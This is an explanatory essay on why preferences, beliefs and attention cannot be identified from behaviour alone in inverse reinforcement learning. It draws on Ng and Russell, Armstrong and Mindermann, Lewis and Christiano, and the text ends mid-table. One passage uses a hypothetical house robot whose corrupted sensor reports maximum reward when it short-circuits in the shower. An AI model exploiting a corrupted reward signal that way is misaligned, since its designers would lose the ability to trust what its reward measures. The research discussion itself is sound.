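# Identifying preferences, beliefs and attention from behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

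## Why the same behaviour can have several explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its recorded behaviour. The agent may be a driver, a shopper or a mouse in a maze. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes numerically, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In the inverse problem, the analyst starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function.

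Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict behaviour under untried conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied, so past data could not show how Danes would respond to a much lower tax. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict behaviour under other rates. Machine-learning researchers have more often wanted the reward function so they can train a machine with it. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved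 route quality by 16 to 24%.

Predictions about untried conditions depend on inferring preferences correctly, but the same behaviour can fit different preferences. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, may expect a dry day, or may not have thought of the umbrella. An observer who sees only that she left without one cannot tell which explanation is correct.

### The model of the agent

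Most of the field uses a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s from a set S, and the agent picks an action a from a set A. The transition probability T(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s,a) is the immediate payoff. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a payoff for each step it is delayed. With β = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step counts as 9 now.

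A policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards. An action's value is what it pays at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states. An agent that never errs takes the action with the highest Q in every state, so V(s) is that highest Q.

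People are less tidy. The same person in the same recorded state does different things on different days, and a model of flawless choice cannot account for that. Most work therefore assumes softmax choice, a rule under which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Here the sum runs over all actions b, and σ sets the amount of noise. The logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b is (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/σ, so only differences in value matter. With σ = 1, an action worth one unit more than its only alternative has log-odds of 1, and the agent takes it 73% of the time. With σ = 0.1, the same difference makes the choice almost certain. For a softmax agent, V(s) becomes σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), a smoothed version of the maximum. The examples below use σ = 1.

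Even this rule has two explanations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) first derives it as economists do: the agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include random shocks that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning derivation, there are no hidden shocks, and the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. Once the shocks and the bonus are scaled to match, both versions turn the same reward into the same policy, so records of states and actions cannot be used to tell them apart. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because r is the same in both versions.

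Beliefs enter the model through T. An observer with enough data can measure how often rain follows a grey morning, but the agent calculates Q from its own estimate of T, which may be wrong. The agent can also be mistaken about the present state. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on how inverse reinforcement learning fails when its model of the agent is wrong, describe a person who travels to a café without knowing that it has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person has full knowledge will infer some other aim, such as a wish for a walk.

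Attention acts at a different point, by determining which options the agent compares. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023), a theoretical paper on choice, describes a step called consideration, in which a person narrows the menu to the options they will examine before choosing among only those. In longer tasks, attention also limits the information the agent uses to plan, as when a driver plans a path down a street without noticing a parked car.

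### The problem that Ng and Russell posed

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of recovering a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. The observer knows T and β, and the agent makes no mistakes, so beliefs and attention raise no difficulty. Even so, many reward functions fit the behaviour.

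The reason is visible in their main theorem, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Let the reward depend on the state alone, and write it as a list R with one entry per state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(T_π − T_a)(I − βT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − βT_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state to an agent that follows π forever. T_π and T_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, so their difference compares where the policy leads next with where a would lead. The condition holds when no one-step departure from the policy would increase the agent's expected value. Because the inequalities are linear in R, the rewards that satisfy them generally form a region rather than a single point. R = 0 always lies in that region, since every policy is optimal when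 all rewards are zero.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes no optimal policy in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The ambiguity is harmful when rewards describe different incentives but lead to the same behaviour in the only environment where the agent has been observed. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates, favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. These heuristics produce an answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the analyst, not from the agent's behaviour.

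Assuming softmax choice removes a little of this ambiguity. An agent with zero reward would choose evenly among its actions, so uneven choices rule out indifference, and how often someone takes the worse option is evidence of how much worse it is. But much ambiguity remains. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r(s,a) = log π(a|s) fits any policy π. Every state then has value log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so Q equals the immediate reward and the softmax rule reproduces π exactly. Because all future values are zero, the fit holds under any transition beliefs and any discount factor.

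An agent with this reward does everything for its own sake. For example, a student with this reward who revises every evening before an exam does so because she likes revising. A more natural explanation is that she wants to do well in the exam. Both explanations fit her behaviour so far equally well, but if the exam were cancelled, the first predicts that she would carry on revising and the second that she would stop.

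### Identification and estimation error

Econometrics has precise terms for this situation. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of more than two dozen senses of "identification" in economics, starts from what unlimited data of a given kind would reveal. Someone who only watches an agent act would learn its policy and nothing else about it. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same distribution of the data. A quantity is identified if, under the stated assumptions, no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. It is partially identified if the data rule out some values but leave more than one possible. Analysts usually settle harmless ambiguities, such as the units of reward, by convention.

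More data of the same kind reduces estimation error. Suppose a person chooses an option with a true probability of 73%. The observed share will typically miss that figure by about 4 percentage points after 100 independent choices, and by less than half a point after 10,000. More such data does not fix a failure of identification, because observationally equivalent explanations make the same predictions about past and future data alike. Lewbel therefore places identification logically before estimation, since no estimator can be relied on to converge to a quantity that is not identified. He traces the textbook case to 1915, when the economist Philip Wright noticed that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, revealed by shifts in demand. Better measurement of prices and quantities would only have given a more precise estimate of the supply curve mistaken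 for demand.

Rawat and Rust show the size of the problem by counting. In each state the probabilities of the actions sum to one, so a policy supplies |A| − 1 free numbers per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in all, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. An explanation has to fill in much more:

| Part of the explanation | Free numbers | With 10 states and 3 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | \|S\|\|A\| | 30 |
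| Transition beliefs | \|S\|\|A\|(\|S\| − 1) | 270 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 1 |
| Total unknown | \|S\|²\|A\| + 1 | 301 |
| Supplied by the policy | \|S\|(\|A\| − 1) | 20 |

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns slightly differently, but the conclusion is the same. The table leaves out attention, which would add more unknowns if it could also vary. Even if the beliefs and the discount factor are known, 30 rewards must be recovered from 20 numbers. That is one reward too many for each state, and the surplus corresponds to potential shaping, a change to the reward function that leaves the policy unchanged in one environment but can change it in another.

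If there are fewer equations than unknowns, at least one unknown cannot be identified, but the count doesn't show which. Some combinations of the unknowns may still be identified.

### Beliefs against preferences: the umbrella

Even a single decision can have several explanations. Carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility (economists' term for reward in one-off choices) by 1, and getting wet lowers it by L. She believes that the chance of rain is p, and an umbrella keeps her completely dry. Her expected utility is therefore −1 if she carries it and −pL if she leaves it at home, so under softmax choice the log-odds of carrying it are pL − 1.

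Suppose she carries the umbrella on 73% of mornings, so the log-odds are 1 and pL = 2. She might think rain unlikely (p = 0.2) and hate getting wet (L = 10), or she might expect rain half the time (p = 0.5) and mind getting wet much less (L = 4). Ten years of observations would give a very precise estimate of pL but could not determine p and L separately.

Since p cannot exceed 1, L must still be at least 2, so getting wet is certainly worse for her than carrying the umbrella. In Lewbel's terms, the product pL is identified and L is partially identified. That is too little information for many purposes. For example, if both people come to trust a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 50%, the first will carry the umbrella 98% of the time while the second stays at 73%. If a friend books either of them a taxi when a downpour is certain, and the ride costs the passenger 6 units, the first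 person will be better off and the second worse off.

Economists face the same ambiguity in laboratory experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) considers six hypothetical proposers, each with one of two utility functions and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four want only their own money and offer half because they expect that lower offers would be refused too often. Another selfish proposer, who believes that even a tiny offer has about an even chance of acceptance, offers a quarter. Inferring a taste for fairness from an even split therefore requires an assumption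 about what proposers expect.

### Attention against preferences: the 40% option

Attention can cause worse errors in inferring preferences. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between options A and B and takes A 40% of the time. If she always notices both, she likes B better on the whole, because the log-odds of A are log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4.

Now suppose that she always notices B but notices A only half the time, and takes B by default when she doesn't notice A. To take A 40% of the time overall, she must take it 80% of the time when she notices it. The log-odds of her taking A when she notices it are then log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, so the same choices now imply that she prefers A instead of B.

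*Attention Overload* (2021), which models choice from crowded menus, calls the probability that a person considers an option its attention frequency. In the example, A's attention frequency multiplied by the chance that the person takes A once she notices it must equal 0.4, so the attention frequency can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. She prefers B if it is above 0.8, prefers A if it is below 0.8, and is indifferent if it is exactly 0.8. The observer therefore cannot tell which option she prefers, whereas the umbrella data did show that getting wet was the worse outcome.

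A shopkeeper with these sales figures needs to know which explanation is right before deciding whether to promote A or drop it. If every customer already notices A, a prominent display will leave its share at 40%. If half of them overlook it, a display that everyone sees will double its share to 80%, and dropping A as unpopular would remove the product most customers prefer.

### What could break the tie

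Observing more choices of the same kind will not help in any of these cases. The approaches that follow differ in what they require an observer to assume, or observe in addition, to decide between the explanations.

Economists have traditionally assumed that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. In the umbrella example, this sets p to the actual frequency of rain, so L can be inferred. Manski finds the assumption often extremely implausible and would rather ask people for their probabilities. When the reward is not in doubt, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis that assumes servers want to win and infers what they believe about their serves.

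Other solutions require more varied behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing two softmax agents with the same reward function in sufficiently different environments determines that function up to a constant, provided that both agents plan rationally. For attention, the natural thing to vary is the menu of options, and *Attention Overload* assumes that an option's attention frequency never rises when the menu grows. For tasks with many steps, such as driving, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models how limited attention simplifies the agent's planning problem, then uses the agent's behaviour to estimate its attentional biases, which are systematic tendencies to notice or ignore certain things. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) starts with behaviour that could equally come from a biased user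 in one environment or an unbiased user in a rescaled one, and looks to active intervention to tell the two apart.

An observer can also leave open which of several reward functions is the true one when they explain the behaviour equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the observer often does not need a unique reward function, because any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough to compute an optimal policy.

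## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

Softmax choice allows for random errors, but many human errors are systematic. If someone underestimates how long every job will take, an algorithm that models errors as random will infer a preference from the repeated mistake. An observer might therefore want to infer a person's aims and biases together from their behaviour, without assuming anything about their competence.

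Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their biases. They argue that this holds even for an observer who knows the environment and the person's complete policy, and so can predict every action. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that the policy always picks the same action in the same state and that rewards lie between −1 and 1.

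The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). It represents everything that affects how a person turns preferences into actions, including skill, false beliefs, forgetfulness and short-sightedness. A decomposition of a policy π is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Many pairs satisfy this equation, and the observer has to find the one that describes the person.

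### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem also covers the case where the observer fixes the planner first. If that planner can produce π at all, then by definition it does so for some reward function.

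An observer who thinks all planners are equally likely learns nothing about a person's rewards from the person's policy. Suppose the person faces three kinds of morning and has two possible actions on each, which makes 2³ = 8 possible policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function on a finite list of candidates. For any given reward function, exactly one-eighth of the possible planners assign it the policy that the person follows. The observed behaviour therefore has probability 1/8 under every reward function, so seeing it does not change the observer's beliefs about the rewards. To learn anything about the rewards, the observer has to treat some planners as more likely than others before seeing the policy, and cannot get those probabilities from the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to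 be follows from statements about what is.

Observing the agent in more environments does not necessarily reduce this ambiguity, unlike the one Ng and Russell found. More environments only make the policy longer, and a planner that ignores the reward can return a policy of any length.

### Three decompositions that fit everyone

The theorem matters more because three of the alternatives are easy to build from any policy. If the umbrella owner carries her umbrella on grey mornings unless she is late, and never on clear ones, a sensible observer would conclude that she wants to stay dry but forgets the umbrella when she is rushed.

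One alternative pairs an indifferent planner, which returns her policy whatever the reward, with a reward that is always zero. On this account she wants nothing and acts purely out of habit. Another pairs a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else. The last pairs an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of -1 for doing what she does. The table gives the rewards for carrying the umbrella and for leaving it, in that order.

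| Morning | What she does | Indifferent planner | Greedy planner | Anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, on time | Carries it | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Grey, late | Leaves it | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Clear | Leaves it | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but they have different implications for how to help her. If she forgets umbrellas when rushed, a reminder on late grey mornings would help her. With zero reward, no reminder could help or harm her. With the greedy planner's reward, she wants to leave the umbrella behind when she is late, and a successful reminder would lower her reward by 1. With the anti-greedy planner's reward, the reminder would help, but so would taking the umbrella from her on the mornings when she remembers it.

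Armstrong and Mindermann call these decompositions degenerate. The decompositions also give trivial accounts of her mistakes. The indifferent and greedy versions imply that she never makes any, while the anti-greedy version implies that she makes the worst available choice every morning.

### The cost of not knowing the reward

An assistant that cannot tell which reward function is right might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such caution can achieve little, using a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The theorem concerns machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot whose sensor reports the maximum reward when it short-circuits in the shower. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true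 reward a machine gets than the best policy would have.

Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that any true reward function may occur with any kind of corruption. For every world with true reward R there is then a mirror world with true reward 1 − R, in which a different corruption produces the same signal. The machine receives identical information in both worlds, so it behaves identically. If it earns G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most that any policy could earn in the original world and m the least. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror world is t − m, and the two regrets are:

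Original world: M − G

Mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible policy in either world, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

For example, suppose the robot has ten hours to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower, and that one activity is worth 1 an hour and the other nothing. Eight hours of baking loses 2 if baking is the valuable activity and 8 if showering is. An even split loses 5 either way, which is the smallest worst-case loss of any division. The worst policy, ten hours of the wrong activity, loses 10.

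Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy as a corrupted signal of their reward function. If every reward function is a candidate, then so is its negative, and an assistant cannot maximise both. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves a related result that when the set of candidates is varied enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under at least one of them.

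These results describe the worst case but not how likely it is. An observer with good reason to dismiss the mirror-image reward can do much better than half. Everitt and colleagues find their theorem unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the signal and the truth. They then limit the corruption, for instance by assuming that the designers have made certain states safe. For human preferences, the question is which assumptions could play the same role.

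### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

The usual answer is to prefer the simplest explanation. Past sunrises are compatible with the hypothesis that the sun will stop rising next Tuesday, but people dismiss that hypothesis because it adds a needless complication. Perhaps the degenerate decompositions of behaviour into preferences and biases can be dismissed for the same reason.

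Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A simplicity prior gives less initial weight to explanations whose shortest programs are longer, typically halving the weight for each extra bit.

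The argument compares the complexity of each decomposition with that of the policy. If a decomposition fits, running its planner on its reward function yields the policy. The instruction to do this is short, so no decomposition that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce a degenerate decomposition. For the indifferent planner, it wraps the policy in a function that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, it defines a reward function that returns 1 when an action matches the policy and adds a rule for picking the action with the highest reward. Changing the signs gives the anti-greedy version. All three are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, and so than the simplest decomposition that fits.

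"Slightly" needs a definition, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting any decomposition into one of the degenerate ones, or into its own negative, never adds more than c bits to the shortest program. The formal proof is then brief. Converting the simplest decomposition that fits the behaviour gives a degenerate one that also fits and is at most c bits longer.

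The argument for the negated reward is similar. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that maps each reward R to the policy p would produce for −R. The two minus signs in the pair (−p, −R) cancel, so it produces the same policy as (p, R). In a c-reasonable language, the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c bits. In the umbrella example, the negated account is that she wants to get wet but mistakenly takes an umbrella on most grey mornings, and leaves without one only when she is too rushed to make that mistake.

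### What remains a conjecture

The proofs show that the degenerate decompositions are close to the minimum complexity, but they don't establish how complex the sensible one is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition sensible if it agrees with human judgements about when someone is being rational. They argue that such a decomposition is much more complex than the minimum, so a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate ones. They label this an informal conjecture, since formally defining a sensible decomposition would nearly solve the original problem.

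They argue in part that human bias is intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to state how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how prone this person is to it. These details make the sensible decomposition complex, but they also make the policy complex, because a complete record of what someone would pay already includes the effect of the digits. The argument therefore depends on how much complexity the decomposition adds to that of the policy.

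Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that the policy shows that both hunger and irrelevant digits raise what someone will pay for chocolate, but not which is a reason and which is a mistake. They cite evidence that people label such influences differently. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People who faced the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices violate expected-utility theory, disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a million sets of labels were each defensible, picking one would take about 20 bits of information beyond the policy.

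Even so, the labels might add no complexity. If people's brains do pursue something like a reward function and make mistakes along the way, the shortest program for the policy might work that way too. The sensible decomposition would then be the simplest, with the degenerate versions a few bits behind, and the proved results would still hold. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a ten-bit gap would favour the sensible decomposition by about a thousand to one. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that thinkers have spent thousands of years looking for a simple rule leading from behaviour to preferences, without success, which they call indicative but not a proof. The claim that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate decomposition therefore depends on a conjecture that is plausible but unproved.

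The objection based on the negated reward is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on a conjecture. Even if the sensible decomposition were the simplest, its negative would be nearly as simple. A programmer can often write the negative directly, at almost the same length, by replacing "highest" with "lowest" and gains with losses. Any remaining difference in length would then be due to the notation and give no information about the person.

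### Changing the language or the planners

A peculiar choice of language could reverse these results. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine one in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible decomposition and every other pair needs an extremely long program. The complexities that two languages assign to an object differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. They require only that the language have a loop that finds a maximum, a minus sign, and a way to wrap one function in another. To make the sensible decomposition unusually short, a designer would have to build a theory of human error into the language, and would therefore already have supplied the missing information.

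A more serious objection is that the argument allows any function to be a planner. Nobody believes that the umbrella owner would act the same way whatever she wanted, but requiring planners to respond to the reward would not help much. For any observed policy and any reward function R, there is a planner that returns that policy for R and acts optimally for every other reward function. Excluding short-sighted planners does not help much either. An agent that plans perfectly for the distant future would also follow the observed policy if it earned 1 for each matching action and nothing for any other, since no other policy could earn more. The reward log π(a|s), which fits any softmax agent, is likewise built from the observed policy.

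Other repairs change the measure of complexity. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and limiting that of the planner alone favours the greedy one. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and reward should be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in others can divide the complexity in any proportion. They also consider measures that penalise a program's running time. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, so its complexity stays low under these measures. For the greedy and anti-greedy planners they only sketch a proof, which assumes that a planner can read the reward function's source code.

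Much tighter restrictions on the planner do narrow down the reward. One is to assume softmax choice. Another, which later researchers have tried, is to learn the planner from data while keeping it close to rational. Such restrictions are assumptions, made in advance, about what kinds of mistake a person can make. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that softmax choice is the wrong assumption because it leaves no room for systematic bias. They accept that some restriction is necessary, and hope that a few weak assumptions about planners and rewards, combined with enough data, would determine the rest.

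### How people read one another

People seem to solve this problem every day. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues observe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we routinely infer what others are trying to do even when their actions fail, which is how we know when to help. If this inference were impossible, it would be hard to explain how people do it, or why different onlookers so often agree.

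Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as well. Since behaviour and simplicity alone cannot produce these judgements, people who agree must share further assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hold that people do not learn them from observation. The reply explains why onlookers agree, but it doesn't show that they are right, because they could share a mistaken assumption. The disagreements over the Allais paradox also suggest that the shared assumptions do not extend to difficult cases.

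An observer cannot avoid the difficulty by asking people what they want, because speech is also part of the policy. When the umbrella owner says that she hates getting wet, she is earning a reward for saying so under the greedy account, and making another blunder under the negated account. To take her remark as evidence of her preferences, the observer must make the reasonable but normative assumption that people usually know what they want and tell the truth about it.

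An appendix to the paper uses a poker game to illustrate a different assumption. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the winner the money. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her exactly opposite rewards and opposed beliefs about who will win.

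Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that an observer can read the algorithm Alice runs. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. The first Alice evidently wants money and the second wants Bob. This conclusion assumes that the variables inside the algorithm mean what their labels suggest, so that one called "probability of winning" does represent that probability. A human brain has no such labels, and someone would first have to work out what its internal states stand for. They concede that with a human Alice one could look at other occasions, such as games in which she knew Bob's cards, but they say that people who interpret those occasions already bring many normative assumptions.

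Advertising raises the same problem with more at stake. Suppose a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement, the person buys the product, and the system concludes that the person likes it. The purchase is equally consistent with a rational buyer who wants the product whenever the advertisement has appeared and with a buyer whose preferences never changed but whose behaviour the advertisement overrode. A complete policy includes what people do under manipulation, but nothing in it distinguishes those actions from the rest.

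### The principle of charity

Philosophers encountered this problem before computer scientists did. Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the sentences mean, but needs to know what the sentences mean to work out what the speaker believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe Davidson's solution as holding one factor fixed while studying the other. The interpreter does this through the principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs. Davidson regarded this principle as a necessary part of interpretation.

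Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, widened the question to include desires. He imagines an interpreter who must work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from every physical fact about him, including his history, the state of every particle in his body and what he would do in other circumstances. This is far more information than a policy, since it includes the workings of Karl's brain. Lewis still thinks the interpreter needs constraints, which he draws from common-sense ideas about people. Two of them are directly relevant to the degenerate decompositions. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter must represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to by the interpreter's own standards, with allowance for errors that his upbringing and evidence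 would naturally have caused.

These principles rule out all three explanations of the umbrella owner's behaviour. Under the indifferent planner with zero reward, she has no reason to carry an umbrella, and under the anti-greedy planner she has a reason not to, so both violate Rationalization. The greedy planner satisfies Rationalization, because she gets what she wants every morning. But it violates Charity, because hardly anyone values, for its own sake, carrying an umbrella on grey mornings when they are on time and leaving it behind on mornings when they are late. The principles serve the purpose that Armstrong and Mindermann assign to normative assumptions.

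Lewis was more hopeful than Armstrong and Mindermann. He accepted that some desires might be genuinely indeterminate, such as a compulsive thief's confused desires. But if someone proved that two quite different interpretations satisfied every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that some constraints remained undiscovered. He held that the constraints are part of what the words "belief" and "desire" mean, so an account that breaks them is not about desires. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that further constraints are needed, but their evidence that people disagree about rationality makes it doubtful that common sense contains a single set.

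Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a similar doubt in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. Three charitable interpreters with different values and evidence will interpret the same person in three ways. Decision theory, which Lewis used to make Rationalization precise, does not remove this variation. In the version that Lewis and Davidson relied on, a person's preferences generally determine only the products of probability and utility. As with the umbrella data, even complete knowledge of her preferences can then fail to show which of two propositions she thinks is more likely, such as a successful career and snow in London, or a successful career and snow in Copenhagen.

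Dependence on the interpreter is a serious flaw for Lewis, because he wanted to show that the physical facts determine what Karl desires. A designer who only wants a helpful machine can accept this dependence, but must decide whose idea of a sensible desire the machine will use. If the designer and the user have different values, a machine that interprets the user charitably may attribute the designer's values to the user.

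### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* by considering what an inferred goal is for. He poses a deliberately easy version of the problem, in which the solver has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The solver must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

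A solver that only has to match a human expert can copy the table without inferring the expert's goals. The greedy decomposition would also work, since a machine that maximises the reward in that decomposition does exactly what the person did. Goals become useful when a machine has to do better than the expert, and it then has to separate the expert's mistakes from the behaviour worth keeping. Christiano therefore regards the model of human error as "the main affair" rather than a detail to add later.

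Machine learning engineers ordinarily improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. This cannot separate a person's preferences from their biases, because a perfectly accurate model of the person reproduces their mistakes along with everything else. Armstrong's *preferences as an instinctive stance* also distinguishes predicting people from identifying their preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people treat others as rational agents in order to predict them. Armstrong attributes preferences in order to satisfy them, and accurate predictions do not show that the attributed preferences are right.

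Christiano also doubts that anyone can write down the error model. He expects describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals to be about as hard as modelling human behaviour completely. Asking what the brain is optimising does not help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same objection to theories that explain biases as the best use of limited mental resources in an ancestral environment.

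Christiano judges the problem to be difficult but does not prove it impossible, and he exempts narrow tasks. A person driving somewhere behaves almost rationally, and a simple model of their remaining errors is roughly correct, so inverse reinforcement learning can recover a usable goal. He doubts the method would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision extend well beyond any simple domain.

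## Recovering preferences by observing rational agents in several environments

Christiano's exemption for narrow tasks suggests assuming a form of rationality and working out how much of the reward function can be inferred from people's behaviour. The usual assumptions are that the agent follows the softmax rule, plans ahead with a known discount factor and has correct beliefs about where its actions lead. These assumptions fix the planner, so only the reward function is unknown, but behaviour in one environment still does not determine it.

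### Every reward that fits one environment

For a softmax agent with σ = 1, the logarithm of an action's probability equals its value minus the value of the state: log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s,a) with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if the observer picks any number V(s) for each state and calculates r from the formula, an agent with that reward will follow π and its values will be the chosen numbers. With these values, Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), and the smoothed maximum of Q over actions is V(s) + log Σ π(a|s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. The chosen numbers therefore solve the agent's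 planning problem, which has only one solution.

The rewards that fit one environment therefore form a family with one free number per state, which explains the surplus of unknowns counted earlier. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward log π(a|s). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that many maximum-entropy algorithms effectively make V constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

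Any two rewards in the family differ by Φ(s) − β Σ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′), where Φ, the potential, is the difference between their value functions. This is the potential shaping mentioned earlier, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Economists reached the same result separately. Rawat and Rust trace the first step to Hotz and Miller (1993), who recovered differences in Q from the log-odds of observed choices. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left once the transition probabilities and discount factor are known.

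Suppose a woman starts each month as either a member or a non-member of a gym, and chooses whether to stay as she is or switch. Her reward is 1 for staying a member, −1 for joining, and 0 for leaving or staying out. With a discount factor of 0.9, she joins in 60% of the months that she starts as a non-member.

Now suppose joining also requires a deposit of 9, and a member gets 10 back when she leaves and 1 a month in interest while she stays. A refund of 10 next month is worth exactly 9 to her now, so the deposit changes none of her decisions. The potential is 10 for a member and 0 for a non-member.

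| Reward function | Stay a member | Leave | Stay out | Join | Joining rate, β = 0.9 | Joining rate, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
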